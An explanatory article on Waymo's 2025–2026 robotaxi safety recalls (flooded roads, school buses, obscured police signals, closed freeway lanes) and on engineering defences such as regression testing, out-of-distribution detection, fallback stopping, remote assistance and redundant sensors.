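On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, this happened in San Antonio and the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

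The system had sensed the water and recognized it as a possible danger. Waymo defines the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads, which suggests the fault was in how the car responded. But the filing doesn't include the system's estimate of the depth. Cameras and lidar can't measure the depth of muddy water, so the system may also have underestimated it.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars stopped, or started to stop, but then set off again too early. The driving system is designed to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. While a car was waiting, the system sometimes calculated that the car might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle,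 so the car moved off.

Those features weren't new, but they caused this behaviour only after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Waymo put the release on most of its fleet in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. This illustrates Koopman's point that an update can invalidate earlier experience. The cars had driven millions of miles with the same features, but that experience didn't show how they would behave once engineers changed the prediction software.

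Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

The violations continued, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported that the fix was in place, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

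Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The 12 citations in its filing fell within about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received about 34 more during the roughly 20 weeks of school between the start of April and NHTSA's announcement. The lack of new citations is decent evidence that the cars improved, provided that police and schools issued citations as readily as before, but citations only cover violations that somebody catches.

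### A police officer hidden from view

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car reached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the intersection looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

This account comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) on AutoSpies, a car enthusiasts' site. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms the main point, that the car had followed the officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report of a very similar collision, possibly the same one, in Austin that month, at 8 mph and with no reported injuries.

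The car had sensed the officer and recognized the signal, since it obeyed. It is less clear what went wrong after that. The system may have stopped tracking the officer once other vehicles blocked the view, much as Uber's system discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever her label changed. Or it may have kept the officer in its record but treated the signal as no longer valid. A human driver would normally remember the signal while a lorry passed in front of the officer.

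To expose this fault, a tester would have to run the whole sequence, including the moment when the officer disappears.

Waymo began installing an update in mid-September, more than four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It filed safety recall 26E087 on 19 November.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo started using freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in spring 2026.

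Six of these were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars drove past ramp closure signs that, according to Waymo, they didn't recognize. The cameras probably recorded the signs, but the filing doesn't address this.

The other seven were in the Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. The system may well have detected the cones as objects, because the cars passed between them. But a single cone looks the same at the edge of an open lane as it does across the entrance to a closed one, so the software has to interpret the whole row to recognize a closure.

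Elliot Slade, a passenger on a ride that month, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Either explanation fits his account.

Waymo took its cars off the freeways and prepared a software update, which it installed between 16 and 29 June. The update helps the cars recognize construction zones better, ranks these zones above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when the system detects that it may already be in a construction zone. The safety recall covered 3,871 cars, and Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

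Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave the Associated Press different dates, saying that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November and that another tried on 6 November to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026).

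The two sets of dates are compatible if the department's incidents are among the first eight and the three on 9 November came later. They could also be conflicting dates for the same three cars. Either way, the recall documents put the total at 11.

The department's freeway ban of 11 November covers both testing and operating driverless cars. The department pointed out that the latest incidents followed an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective action over the May incidents. To return to freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets, the second such pause since the service began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

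Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November for 4,488 cars and was still working on a remedy. It has attributed the incidents to unusual circumstances, which leaves it unclear whether the cars failed to recognize the closures or recognized them but gave them too little weight.

The company stresses that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that it calls the November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology. Its cars still make more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, where they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But 11 entries into closed lanes are too few to show that driving into one is safe. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of injuring someone, there would be a 5% chance that all 11 caused no injuries.

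### What a failed fix shows about testing

Waymo tested these fixes, and its school bus filing mentions "successful validation" before the update went out. The freeway problem had already come back once before June. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents and introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures, but seven cars entered the Bay Area zone in May.

Engineers test a fix on the cases that prompted it. The 13 spring entries happened on three days, and cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the entries may represent only about three different situations.

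Suppose a fix works for 90% of the kinds of closure that the system used to mishandle. It would have a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing tests on three different kinds. If all 13 entries had been at different kinds of closure, the chance of passing tests on all of them would be 25% (0.9¹³). Engineers would need to test 29 different kinds to have a 95% chance of finding one where the fix fails. Simulation can supply many of these by varying the cones, signs, lighting and police vehicles.

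The June update may have helped even though incidents continued in the autumn. Waymo expanded its fleet over the summer and added freeway service in Austin in September, so its cars probably met more closures. The failure rate per closure could have fallen by half while the number of incidents stayed the same. To judge the update, a regulator would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly as well as how many they entered.

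A fix can also create a new problem, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. Giving construction zones more weight might make a car brake hard for a few cones left on the shoulder. Engineers therefore have to repeat their old tests after every change, including tests of behaviour that the change wasn't supposed to affect.

### Narrowing the operational design domain

If engineers can't yet make a car handle a hazard, they can keep the car away from it. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. The cars didn't need any new ability to judge water. NHTSA (2026) treats this as an interim remedy and requires Waymo to describe the final one in an amended report.

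Regulators can also use the operational design domain as a legal limit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles must approve changes to it, and Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) records that the department approved an expanded domain in November 2025. The freeway ban later removed part of it.

This defence works quickly, but it depends on someone knowing roughly where and when the hazard will occur. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the limits it had imposed in April weren't enough. An operator can map a construction zone that the road agency has announced, but not a lane that the police closed two minutes ago, so keeping its cars away from such lanes means keeping them off freeways altogether. The cars then drive more on city streets, where there are generally more crashes per mile.

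### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A driving system can also check whether an input resembles its training data, and drive more cautiously if it doesn't. Researchers call this check out-of-distribution detection.

The simplest check for an unfamiliar image uses the network's own confidence. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed in 2016 that networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones they label correctly. But the difference isn't reliable. In the same study, a network trained to read handwritten digits classified random noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%.

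Other methods examine the numbers inside the network. Suppose that one layer produces the numbers hᵢ for a new image, and that in training each of these had an average of μᵢ and a typical spread of σᵢ. The distance from the training data is then

D² = Σ (hᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ²

If one of the numbers is usually 5, give or take 1, and the new image produces 9, that number alone adds 16 to D². A fuller version of the formula also accounts for numbers that tend to rise and fall together. The system raises an alarm when D² exceeds a limit that engineers chose.

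Developers can also train several networks from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. The outputs usually match on familiar scenes and often differ on strange ones. But the networks learn from the same examples, so they may all make the same mistake with high confidence.

Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs raises too many false alarms, because nearly everything a car encounters is familiar. Suppose one camera frame in 100,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches every such frame but also raises an alarm for 1% of the familiar ones. In 100,000 frames, it raises one true alarm and about 1,000 false ones. At ten frames per second, that is a false alarm about every ten seconds and a true one about every three hours.

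Passengers would not accept a car that stopped at every alarm. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. Engineers can get closer to that rate by ignoring alarms that last only a frame or two, but successive frames look much alike, so a strange reflection on a wet road may set off the alarm for several seconds. They can also match the car's response to the strength of the evidence, for example by having it slow slightly at first and stop only if the alarm continues.

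Such a detector would have done little to help Waymo's cars at school buses, because the system recognized the buses but wrongly prioritized getting out of the way over waiting. Officers and traffic cones are also common sights in cities. The detector is more likely to help with objects or weather missing from the training data, but such cases are harder to find in the recall record.

### Stopping safely and asking for help

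When a driving system detects that it can't continue normally, it needs to bring the car to a safe state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. This usually means stopping, preferably out of traffic.

A car travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, needs about 140 metres to stop if it brakes at a gentle 3 metres per second squared. If the system doesn't recognize a closure until it is 80 metres away, the car has to brake almost twice as hard to stop in time.

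Stopping can also be dangerous. The car in San Antonio should have stopped before the water, but stopping in the middle of the flood would not have helped. On a freeway, another vehicle may hit a stopped car from behind. Waymo's June update slows a car that may be inside a construction zone, which is a sensible compromise. Slowing from 65 to 25 mph cuts the car's kinetic energy by 85% and gives the system more time to find a way out.

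An action that is safe for one car may cause trouble when many cars do it at once. CBS News reports that Waymo robotaxis shut down during a power outage in San Francisco, and a street full of stopped cars can hold up an ambulance. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking ambulances and other priority vehicles, but those features also caused the violations at school buses.

Operators can give a stuck car remote assistance, in which an employee looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a route. The driving system normally keeps control of the steering and brakes. After the spring incidents, Waymo made more of this help available to cars that enter freeway construction zones.

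Remote assistance is much more useful for a stationary car than for a fast one. If an employee takes ten seconds to understand the scene, a car at 65 mph travels about 290 metres in that time. The car also has to request help, or someone has to notice that it needs it, and a system that hasn't recognized a closed lane won't request help with it.

Staffing is another limit. Suppose 4,000 cars each need one minute of help every two hours. On average, about 33 employees would be busy, so a staff of 50 would usually cope. If a power outage made 1,000 cars request help at the same time, those 50 employees would need 20 minutes to answer them all.

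### Redundant sensors and shared failures

Redundant sensors can protect a car from hazards that nobody tested, as long as the sensors don't fail together. Suppose a car has two channels, each with its own sensor and detector, and each channel misses a hazard once in 10,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the hazard once in 100 million encounters.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both. With p for each channel's failure rate and β for the shared portion, the chance that both fail is

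βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, and the second is about one in 100 million. A shared cause behind 1% of the misses therefore makes a joint failure about 100 times as common as it would be if all the misses were independent.

Halving the shared failures would nearly halve the joint failure rate, while eliminating every failure that affects only one channel would reduce it by just 1%. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would also reduce it by no more than 1%.

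Heavy smoke can impair cameras and lidar at the same time. Zoox's safety recall over heavy smoke (26E044) covers 105 vehicles. A car can fail in smoke at any of the three stages: its sensors may not record what is behind the smoke, its software may mistake the smoke for something solid, or the car may recognize the smoke and still drive too fast. Zoox's radar and infrared sensors can help in smoke if the fusion software gives them enough weight.

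Two channels can also share software. All of a car's sensors normally feed the same planner, so adding more sensors would not have kept Waymo's cars waiting at a school bus once the planner had prioritized moving.

Waymo argues in its school bus filing that the cars still had another safeguard, because the sensors and software that detect and avoid people were fully working as they passed the buses. This is a fair point, and no collisions occurred. But a child who steps out from behind a bus may be hidden from every sensor until the last moment, and the law makes drivers wait because they can't count on seeing the child in time.
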